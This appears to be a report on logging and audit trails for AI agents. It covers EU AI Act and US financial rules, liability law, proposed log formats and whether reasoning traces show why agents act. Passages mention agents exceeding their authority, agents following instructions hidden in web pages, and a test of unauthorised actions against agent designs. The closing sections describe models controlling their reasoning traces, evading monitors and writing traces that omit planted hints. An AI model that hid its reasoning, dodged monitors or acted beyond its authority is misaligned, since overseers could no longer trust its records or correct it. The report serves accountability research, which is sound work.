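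Better evidence shouldn't be very hard to get. FINRA could count the investigations that began with a match on the customer identifier, and compare how many requests it sends to firms now with how many it sent before 2020. Researchers could also count suspicious price movements before and after brokers began reporting, as Aitken and his colleagues did for MiFID. They would need a comparison group, such as similar markets abroad, because US trading has changed in many other ways since then.

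## What must AI agents log today, and who is liable for them?

No law requires most companies to log what their AI agents do. The EU's AI Act will require it for some sensitive uses, such as hiring, but not before December 2027. Financial firms already have to keep many of the relevant records, because the rules they follow apply whether a person or a program does the work. For everyone else, the main legal reason to keep a log is that a court may ask for it.

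### Which agents does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies its logging rules to *high-risk* systems, and a system's risk class depends mostly on its purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring of individuals, pricing life and health insurance, critical infrastructure, policing and migration control. Annex I adds AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, mainly where it serves as a safety component.

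An agent that sorts job applications is therefore high-risk. Agents that write software or buy groceries are not high-risk, and neither is the purchasing agent that ordered 2,000 laptops, however much it can spend. OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't doing anything on the list either, although the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

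The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name is the *provider*. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task within a listed use. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. It can't make this argument if the system profiles people, as a system that ranks job candidates does.

A company can also make an agent high-risk without meaning to. If it uses a general office agent to reject job applicants, and the developer never intended the agent for hiring, the company becomes the provider and must build in logging, which I suspect few personnel departments know.

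### New dates and a long exemption

The logging duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its recitals, the delay came about because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not in place on time.

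The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold to private employers for years without the required logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

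How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Providers update agents often, and replacing the language model can greatly change how an agent behaves, so many agents should lose the exemption quickly. But the provider is the first to decide whether a change is significant, and it has an incentive to call each update minor.

The same amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the kinds of system an outside assessor is qualified to examine. That code creates no duty to log anything.

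### Who keeps the log, and for how long?

The main duties are spread over five articles.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
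| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

Suppose a retailer rents a recruitment agent from a software company, which built it on another developer's language model. The software company is the provider, and the retailer is the *deployer*, the party that uses the system professionally. On 10 January 2028 the agent rejects an applicant. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the retailer to keep the agent's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 19*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, sets the same minimum for the provider. Both companies might delete the record in July, so an applicant who learns in September that the agent turned down nearly everyone over 50 may have no logs to examine.

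Six months is much shorter than the three to five years that financial firms must keep staff messages. A regulator could argue that six months isn't "appropriate" for hiring, since discrimination claims often take longer to surface, but a company that wants to delete its logs early will cite the six-month figure in the law.

Both duties also cover only logs under the company's own control. If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the retailer may have no logs to keep. The developer of the language model may hold the most detailed record, including the reasoning trace, but it has no duty under these articles unless it provides a high-risk system itself. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through such a case with a bank's compliance and development teams. They found that the company that builds the recruitment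 system is legally responsible, while the model's developer holds much of the technical information that company needs. ESMA's rule that an investment firm is responsible for its supplier's algorithm creates the same difficulty.

Nobody has to submit these logs routinely. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, an authority must request them and give its reasons, so it needs some suspicion before it can see them. The rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the AI system's role in the decision, but the Act gives her no right to see the log.

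Serious incidents are the exception to this waiting. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days for a death and two for disruption of infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

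Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026 because the amendment didn't postpone its chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so providers seem to have nothing to report before then.

Where one company or group makes both the model and the system built on it, these reports will mostly go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The amendment lets the office order such companies to keep any data and documents it thinks necessary to check compliance, and fine those that refuse. This power is useful because it can make companies keep logs for longer than six months, but it can't recover logs they have already deleted.

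### What must the log contain?

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to allow automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. *Article 12* requires nothing more for nearly all of these systems.

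Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those systems must be able to record at least when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for a recruitment agent, even one that rejects 380 people in a morning. By comparison, RTS 22 requires 65 fields to describe one completed trade.

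The Act doesn't define "event" for this purpose, though a tool call is presumably one. It also doesn't prescribe a file format or require the log to be tamper-evident. It has nothing like the Consolidated Audit Trail's hand-over codes, so the retailer's log and the software company's log could both comply and still be impossible to join. If the recruitment agent asks a background-checking company's agent for a report, no rule requires the two to record a common reference.

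The article also doesn't mention reasoning traces. A provider could leave them out, arguing that they are not events, and a regulator could reply that a risk is hard to identify without them. The provider's instructions must, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, so the retailer should at least be able to read them.

The text gives so little detail that people have interpreted it according to their professions. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* takes an engineering view and recommends logging each time the model produces an output, and keeping records of experiments and versions of the training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or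 check what. If a recruiter approved 380 rejections in four minutes, that speed is probably the most important fact about the morning, but a log of the agent alone would not include it.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. One check is whether the system records its actions in tamper-evident logs, which they took from a manual for auditors rather than from the Act. The check is sensible, but a provider that fails it may not have breached the Act.

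### The standards are not ready

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's official journal, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers.

Two standards deal with logging. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model to support them, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on this technical foundation and connects it to the Act, and so to the presumption of compliance.

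In June 2026 Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, so it has either been published or soon will be. The European edition is further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline. That date comes from an earlier stage of the work and may have changed.

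The contents page of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard, closely follows the three purposes of Article 12. It lists sections on choosing which events to log, reconsidering that choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs. The standard covers AI systems in every sector, so it is likely to be more a method for providers to work out their own log fields than a fixed list. That suits a law that covers both lifts and job applications, but two honest providers of recruitment agents may end up with logs that nobody can compare. Kainan and Hershman (2026) say in *Agentic process evidence* that no widely adopted standard yet exists for agents, and they propose a format.

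The rush to finish has caused a separate argument. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would skip the final formal vote on delayed AI standards that did well at the comment stage, and deal with the comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Because the Act leaves the contents of a log largely unspecified, the committee that writes the standard will in practice decide much of what European companies record.

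### Agents inside financial firms

The AI Act mostly defers to financial law on how financial institutions keep logs. Institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep the logs of their high-risk systems as part of the records they already hold under financial law. A bank whose agent scores loan applicants would put the agent's logs in its existing files, where its usual supervisor can find them, and would often keep them for much longer than six months.

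In the United States, existing rules cover a broker's AI agents, although they don't mention them. If an agent emails a customer about an order, the email is a business communication that the firm must keep. If the agent places an order, the firm must make the usual order record and report the order to the Consolidated Audit Trail. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

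Financial record-keeping rules sometimes fit AI agents poorly. Under SEC Rule 17a-3, a broker's record of a customer order must identify the person who entered or accepted it or, if the customer entered it electronically, note that fact. The rule doesn't provide for a broker's agent that acts on its own. The firm could name the employee responsible for the agent, but the record would then wrongly suggest that a person had handled the order.

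The rules also cover an agent's work only where it produces a familiar kind of record. Suppose a broker's agent reads a customer's file, compares three funds, rejects two and recommends the third. The recommendation is a message, so the firm keeps it. The file search and the rejected funds appear in tool calls, which no US rule clearly requires a broker to keep. European firms have less discretion over what to keep, because MiFID II's general record-keeping duty covers everything a firm does for clients.

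FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, what limits to place on them, and where to require a human check. For generative AI generally, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. Together, these suggestions are close to a specification for an action log, but the report creates no new obligations, so an examiner who found no agent logs would have to rely on an older rule, most likely the duty to supervise.

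Banks have less guidance. SR 26-2, the model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026, excludes agentic AI, so a bank can't use it as a checklist for its agents. Laws such as Regulation B still apply to whatever those agents do. A bank now has more guidance on documenting a conventional statistical model than on documenting an agent that can move money, though there may be good reasons not to set fixed expectations for a technology that changes every few months.

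No newer federal rule appears to require logs of agents' actions as such, and the closest state rules address them only indirectly. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, which is eight times the AI Act's minimum. This rule covers agents that screen job applicants. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require logs from ordinary agents.

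### Who pays for the laptops?

Outside finance, logs matter mainly as evidence in legal claims, and courts have shown little interest in treating the software as a party. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer had a screenshot of the conversation, so he didn't have to depend on the airline's records, but someone whose claim arises from an agent's tool calls will rarely have a screenshot of them.

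California has barred a version of the airline's argument by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that others share the fault, and a good log would help with both.

The laptop dispute falls under contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The buyer can't get out of the order merely by showing that no human wanted 2,000 laptops. But if the companies had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only the buyer followed it, the buyer can avoid the effect of an error that the supplier would have caught by following it too. For example, if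 they had agreed that each agent would repeat the quantity back before confirming, the logs could show which agent skipped that step, which could decide the $1.8 million dispute.

### When the log is missing

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts pressure on companies to produce their records. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

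Suppose an agent managing a family's heating switches it off during a frost, and the pipes burst. The family sues the agent's manufacturer. Once they have shown enough to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. That evidence would likely include the agent's log. If the manufacturer refuses, the family doesn't have to show why. The court must presume that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove that it wasn't.

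A manufacturer that never kept a log has nothing to hand over, but a court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's recitals, this includes a product that lacks logging the law requires. The AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, so a provider that leaves it out takes a real legal risk. The heating agent probably isn't high-risk, and its manufacturer might even see an advantage in recording little. Another rule could still help the family by easing the burden of proof if technical complexity makes their case excessively difficult, but they would have to persuade the court that a defect was likely.

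Another problem is that even a high-risk system's logs may be gone after six months, while the family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

The directive also leaves out much of the harm agents are likely to do. People can claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for professional purposes or data used even partly for them. Companies can't claim, so the directive wouldn't help with the laptops. It wouldn't help the rejected job applicant either, because that loss doesn't fall into any of the categories it covers. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

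American federal courts are more lenient with a company that loses electronic evidence. A company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once it is in a lawsuit or can reasonably expect one. If it fails to do so, and nobody can recover or replace the lost data, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures to cure the harm to the other side. But the court may tell a jury to presume that the data were unfavourable to the company only if it finds that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them.

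Suppose the supplier deletes its agent's logs every 30 days. If the log is deleted before anyone notices the laptop order, the supplier has probably broken no duty. If the buyer complains on day 20 and the supplier carelessly lets the deletion run on day 30, the court may let the buyer tell the jury about the deleted log. The strongest sanctions require proof that the supplier deliberately let the log be deleted, which is hard to show when deletion is automatic. The rule applies only to data that existed and were lost, so a company that never recorded anything can't be sanctioned under it.

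A broker would be much easier to penalise for the same gap. FINRA can fine a member for missing records without an injured customer, a lawsuit or proof of intent, and each record can be traced to a registered firm with a duty to supervise the activity, and often to a person. FINRA requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as securities traders, and it can bar them from the industry. The AI Act is partly similar, since it requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. But nobody needs a licence to sell laptops through an agent, and even a perfect log of the supplier's agent might lead only to an engineer who has since changed jobs and a company that owed the buyer nothing beyond the contract.

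## What would an audit trail for AI agents contain?

An audit trail for AI agents could have the same seven parts as the record of a share order: the event, who or what acted, the responsible company, the time, a link to earlier events, the outcome and any correction. The event and the actor are the hardest to adapt, because there are far more kinds of agent action than of share order, and an agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

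### The laptop order in eight records

Suppose both companies in the laptop case kept good logs and marked every entry with the same task code, T-88. With invented times and details, their records might look like this:

| No. | Time | Whose log | Event | Laptops and price | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:05 | Buyer | Manager instructs the purchasing agent | 200, at most $200,000 | |
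| 2 | 10:14:20 | Buyer | Agent looks up suppliers and picks one | $1,000 each | 1 |
| 3 | 10:14:50 | Buyer | Agent asks the supplier's agent to draw up an order | 200, at most $200,000 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 10:14:51 | Supplier | Supplier's agent accepts the task | 200, at most $200,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 10:15:00 | Supplier | Supplier's agent draws up the order form | 2,000, total $2 million | 4 |
| 6 | 10:15:01 | Buyer | Purchasing agent receives the form | 2,000, total $2 million | 5 |
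| 7 | 10:15:02 | Buyer | Purchasing agent places the order | 2,000, total $2 million | 1, 6 |
| 8 | 10:15:03 | Supplier | Supplier confirms the order | 2,000, total $2 million | 7 |

The error appears in Record 5. The supplier's agent had accepted a task for 200 laptops, but nine seconds later it drew up a form for 2,000. The buyer shares some of the blame, because its agent then placed an order for ten times the manager's limit, and the log contains no sign that any software checked the order against that limit.

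The buyer's log shows 200 going out and 2,000 coming back. But the supplier could claim that the request arrived as 2,000, and only record 4, in the supplier's log, would disprove this.

Without a shared task code, the error could be much harder to find. Suppose the purchasing agent had sent the same supplier two requests that minute, one to order 200 laptops and one to price 2,000 for another office. If a form for 2,000 laptops then came back, anyone matching the records by quantity would pair it with the second request and miss the error.

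The buyer also needs the code when it asks the supplier for evidence, because a request for every record marked T-88 is reasonable. Without the code, the buyer would have to ask for everything the supplier's agent did that morning, including work for other customers, and the supplier would probably refuse. Brokers avoid this problem in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) by recording a common code at each hand-over.

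### What carries over from finance

| Part of the record | What carries over | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One record for each step | Agents have no short list of standard actions |
| Actor | A consistent code for the software | The code must also lead to the agent's model, prompt, memory and tools |
| Responsible company | A standard identifier for each company | Most companies have no licence or supervisor |
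| Time | Synchronised clocks | The record must show whether it came before or after the action |
| Link | Codes shared at each hand-over | An action can depend on several earlier events, some of them old |
| Outcome | Confirmation from the other party | An action can succeed and still be wrong |
| Correction | A duty to fix errors by a deadline | Nobody compares agents' logs and reports the errors back |

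### Too many kinds of event

A broker mostly reports a few standard events, such as receiving, forwarding or cancelling an order, and each has its own fields. AI agents use too many tools for a regulator to design a form for each. A study cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) found 177,436 agent tools in public collections, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

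One proposal treats the tool call as the basic unit, defined as any request from a model for an outside system to read, write, compute or send something. This includes reading, which financial rules mostly ignore. Traders don't have to record which newspaper articles they read before buying a share, but an agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page, so an investigator needs to know which pages it opened.

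*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sorts events into seven types: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person or a more senior system, errors, and changes of state such as starting and stopping. The list is short enough to use, but it is coarse, since looking up the price of a laptop and ordering 2,000 laptops both count as tool calls.

Sharif's format has a bigger drawback for investigators. To protect privacy, it forbids companies from putting an agent's raw inputs and outputs in the log. They store a *hash* instead, a short code computed from the text. Altering even one character of the text changes the hash. In the laptop table, strings of 64 characters would replace the quantities and prices, and an investigator could no longer learn anything from record 5 alone.

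The format doesn't require a company to keep the original texts. If the company kept them in a separate system, the hashes would show whether anyone had changed them. Without the texts, the company can prove that its agent placed an order at 10:15:02 but not how many laptops the order was for.

The format is also far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual draft. The second version, from August, expires on 19 February 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, although the EU had postponed that duty in July.

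### An agent's name is not enough

Under MiFID II, a firm can label an algorithm PICKER-07 and record each material change to it. This works if the software behaves the same way until someone changes it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its stored memory, the tools it can use and a language model that another company may update.

Suppose that on the evening before the laptop order, somebody deleted the line in the purchasing agent's prompt that told it to compare each total with the spending limit. None of the eight records would show the deletion, and the agent's name would be unchanged.

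*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a log designed for this kind of change. The log covers a model from the choice of training data to daily operation, including changes to prompts, data sources and safety filters. It also records approvals and waivers, including who made each decision, the reason and any conditions. It is the nearest equivalent to the change log that MiFID II's technical standard RTS 6 requires for trading algorithms.

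They illustrate the need with an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version of the chatbot the customer used, which prompt was active and who approved its release. At many companies, that information is spread across several software tools and a few email threads.

They also wrote a small open-source program that adds such a log to common AI software with a few lines of code, so the engineering looks manageable, at least on a small scale. Getting managers to enter their reasons for each approval may be harder.

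Chan and colleagues propose that an agent show an identifier to the parties it deals with, perhaps with an "agent card" attached. The card could describe the underlying model and its test results, the agent's goal, tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A supplier could refuse to deal with an agent that has no card, which would give companies a reason to adopt the system before any law required it.

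A card could also have prevented the laptop order, if it had shown the $200,000 limit and the supplier's software had checked it. But a buyer may not want a seller to know how much it is willing to pay, so the card would probably have to show some facts only to certain parties. Chan and colleagues leave open who should see an identifier.

Sharif's format requires an agent identifier and a version number for the agent's software, but the name of the language model is optional. A company could therefore move its agent to a different model without the change showing in the required fields.

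An agent may start several temporary copies of itself for a task that lasts a few seconds. Naming each copy is easy, but the name is of little use unless the log also records which agent started the copy. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no reliable way to tell when an agent had created another.

### Whose authority, and whose number?

Every report to the CAT comes from a broker, an exchange or FINRA, so a regulator always knows whom to contact. An ordinary company could identify itself with the same kind of legal entity identifier that European firms put in their transaction reports. None of the 12 fields that Sharif requires in every record is meant to name the company or person the agent acts for, although the agent's identifier may contain a company's name.

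An audit trail needs to identify more than the company. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from a human user to the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool. They also describe a separate path for information. In record 7, the authority to buy laptops came from the manager, but the figure of 2,000 came from the supplier's agent. These two paths would be hard to tell apart in a log that links each record only to the one before it.

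The link that explains a mistake may also point to a much older record. Suppose the supplier's agent stored a note in June, after another customer's order, that these laptops come in boxes of ten. In November it reads "200" as 200 boxes. The records just before the mistake would look normal, because the cause is the note from five months earlier.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, proposes labelling each link by type. The labels would show whether a belief was derived from a document, an order used a stored belief, or one agent delegated a task to another. An investigator could then trace the order for 2,000 laptops back to the note about boxes, then find every other order that relied on that note.

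Such a link shows that the agent had the note available, but not that the note caused the mistake. Ojewale and colleagues likewise argue that audit trails in general establish the sequence of events, but people still have to work out the cause.

### Before or after?

The rules on clock accuracy are easy to copy. American brokers' clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, and that limit would be more than strict enough for logging a purchase that takes an agent a minute.

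Sharif's second version requires every record to state whether the agent's software wrote it before or after the action. This matters because a record written afterwards might describe a check that nobody made, while one written beforehand can show that a check took place in time.

For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, Sharif would require a record of the authorisation before every payment, delegation and change to an outside system, so a missing record would itself be evidence. But a purchasing agent isn't high-risk under the Act, so this rule wouldn't apply to the laptop order. For other agents, the draft requires a record beforehand only in a few cases, such as when the software blocks a decision or passes it to a person.

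### A successful mistake

Sharif's format allows five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. The order in record 7 would count as a success because the action did what the agent intended, so a search of the log for failures would miss it.

The other party's record is a better test. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent believes it has bought 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The supplier's confirmation in record 8 could serve the same purpose. If the buyer's software had compared it with the manager's instruction in record 1, the company would have found the mistake about a second after placing the order, rather than when the invoice arrived.

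Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers should keep logs too. An email provider, for example, would have its own record of the messages an agent sent. This partly solves a problem with actions that involve only one company's agent, because an investigator could still compare two independent records.

Corrections carry over less well to agents' logs, which have no central checker like the CAT's. None of Sharif's seven event types is a correction, either. A log for agents would also need to distinguish correcting a record from undoing an action. If the buyer cancels the laptop order, the log should keep the original order and add the cancellation as a new event.

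### Do agents break the financial model?

Ren and colleagues argue that financial record-keeping rests on three assumptions that don't hold for agents. The first is that firms can inspect the written logic behind a decision. The second is that the system's information about its positions is in the firm's books, which staff check every day. The third is that a tested version of the system will do the same thing with the same inputs until somebody changes it.

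An agent built on a language model gives a reason in free text, and that reason may be wrong. It keeps memories that never appear in the firm's books. It may also act differently when given the same inputs. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly consistent, but only 20% to 42% accurate.

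An investigator who reruns the laptop order might therefore get a correct order for 200 and learn nothing about the original mistake. Ren and colleagues conclude that an order trail still shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why.

This is a serious objection to copying MiFID II's rules on testing algorithms, but a weaker one to copying order records. Human traders also leave their logic unwritten, remember things that aren't in the books, and can't be rerun. Order records were still useful in the spoofing cases because they showed what traders did, even though they didn't show what traders thought. But investigators could also question a trader's colleagues under oath, and they have no real equivalent for an agent.

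One reply is to move the decision that matters out of the language model. Ren and colleagues describe a design in which the agent can only propose an order. Ordinary software then checks the agent's identity, its limits and any approvals it needs, and issues a single-use permission for that exact order. Its designers tried to get 36 unauthorised actions past three systems:

| System | Unauthorised actions accepted |
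|---|---|
| Agent with no separate check | 36 of 36 |
| Agent with the rules in its prompt | 20 of 36 |
| Agent that can only propose | 0 of 36 |

The third system also let through all eight legitimate orders. The test was very small, and its authors say it only demonstrates the mechanism. But this design would leave a record that doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. In the laptop case, the software would have refused the order at 10:15:02 and logged that the $2 million total exceeded a $200,000 limit.

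Researchers rarely record enough to reconstruct an agent's decision. Ren and colleagues checked the studies in their survey for five things: the inputs with their times, the agent's reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. Of these studies, the most complete one recorded three. Ren and colleagues call their coding of the studies provisional, and commercial systems may record more than research prototypes do.

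### No complete log anywhere

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, raises a different objection. When several agents share a task, the decision is spread over many small steps rather than made in any one of them. The evidence is in separate logs with no common identifier. The main agent has no record of how its helpers reached their results, and the helpers aren't given the wider purpose, so it is unclear who was responsible.

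Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that an investigator needs, such as the context of a decision, the logic behind it and any human override. He then rates how many of them four kinds of system produce without extra logging:

| System | Kinds of evidence fully available |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 of 6 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 |
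| Several AI agents working together | 0 of 6 |

The zero applies only to systems without proper logs, and it comes from Solozobov's own analysis rather than an experiment. He also excludes simpler agents that work alone or delegate in a fixed pattern.

Solozobov's remedy resembles the CAT. Each agent would record the task it received, the limits on its authority, the checks it made and the work it passed on, with codes linking each task to its parts. He expects this to make four of the six kinds of evidence at least partly available. The two exceptions are the logic behind the decision and the point at which the decision would have gone the other way.

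No broker has a complete log of an order's path either, but the law requires every broker to report the hand-over codes. Solozobov points out that a company can't force an outside supplier of AI services to record anything, so his remedy works only where everyone cooperates. This limit has more to do with law and bargaining power than with agents. A large buyer could make the task code a condition of its contracts, and a regulator could require it of everyone.

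Guidance from a 2026 meeting of researchers and AI developers in Singapore would make whoever runs the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping their logs consistent. This makes sense inside one company, but in the laptop case nobody runs software that coordinates both the buyer's and the supplier's agents, so the buyer and supplier would have to agree on a code directly.

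Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could avoid sharing a full record by publishing a signed reference to it, with a few harmless details and a hash of the rest. The supplier could then commit to the contents of record 5 on the day of the order without showing anyone the form, and produce the original only if there was a dispute.

Joining the logs doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the cause of a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but an investigator with a thousand linked records could still have to read many of them.

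### Starting with a few actions

A logging rule doesn't have to cover everything an agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest recording only actions above a certain level of significance, with more detail where the risk is higher. American order audit trails at first covered only shares listed on Nasdaq and took decades to reach their present scope.

A first rule might cover orders and payments above a set value, the deletion of important data, changes to an agent's own permissions, and any task that one company's agent hands to another's. These actions are similar enough across companies to be recorded in fixed fields. An order for laptops, like an order for shares, has a quantity, a price, a buyer and a seller.

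A narrow rule would also be much cheaper to comply with. Suppose each purchase takes 300 tool calls, four of which are on the list. A company whose agents make 50 purchases a day would have to produce 200 standard records a day instead of 15,000.

In the laptop case, though, such a rule might cover only the hand-over in records 3 and 4 and the order in records 7 and 8. An investigator would see that the quantity was 200 at 10:14:51 and 2,000 at 10:15:02, but not which agent had changed it. The rule would therefore have to make each company keep whatever a listed action directly relied on. The buyer would then have to keep record 6, the supplier's order form, which shows that the quantity was already 2,000 when it reached the purchasing agent.

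## Can a log show why an agent acted?

A log can usually show what an agent did and what information it had, but not always why it acted. The reasoning trace sometimes leaves out the real reason, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check. Rerunning the same case with one thing changed, or comparing many of the agent's actions, is often more reliable.

Financial investigators face a similar problem. They infer intent from patterns of orders, as in the Coscia case, and from messages that people wrote for some other purpose. A Barclays trader's request to a colleague for a different Libor figure is convincing evidence because the trader wasn't writing for a regulator. A memo that a salesperson writes to justify selling an annuity deserves less trust, because the salesperson knows a compliance officer may read it.

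### A message or a memo?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes reasoning traces sound more like the trader's message. In its account, training rewards the model for its final answer and doesn't punish it for what it writes on the way, so the trace is "a private space where it can think whatever it wants". Training also favours text that helps the model reach a good answer, so the trace serves a practical purpose, as the trader's request did.

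But the trader had to write clearly enough for a colleague to act, while a trace only has to be useful to the model that writes it. If a remark on a website makes the purchasing agent prefer one supplier, the agent can place the order without mentioning the remark in its trace. The trace may therefore show how the agent carried out a task but not why it chose one option over another.

Newer models are getting better at controlling their reasoning traces, which makes the traces more like memos. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their traces when instructed to, even when they knew they were being monitored. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% for control over its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is also less likely to include incriminating information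 in its reasoning. There may be less to include, because Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. But it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to.

### Planting a hint

Researchers need to know what influenced an answer to test whether a trace is faithful, so they plant the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that reasoned step by step only when a prompt asked them to. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the real question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

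Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the idea to models trained to write out their reasoning. The researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

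Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and bigger models weren't consistently better. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

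| What the hint offered | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
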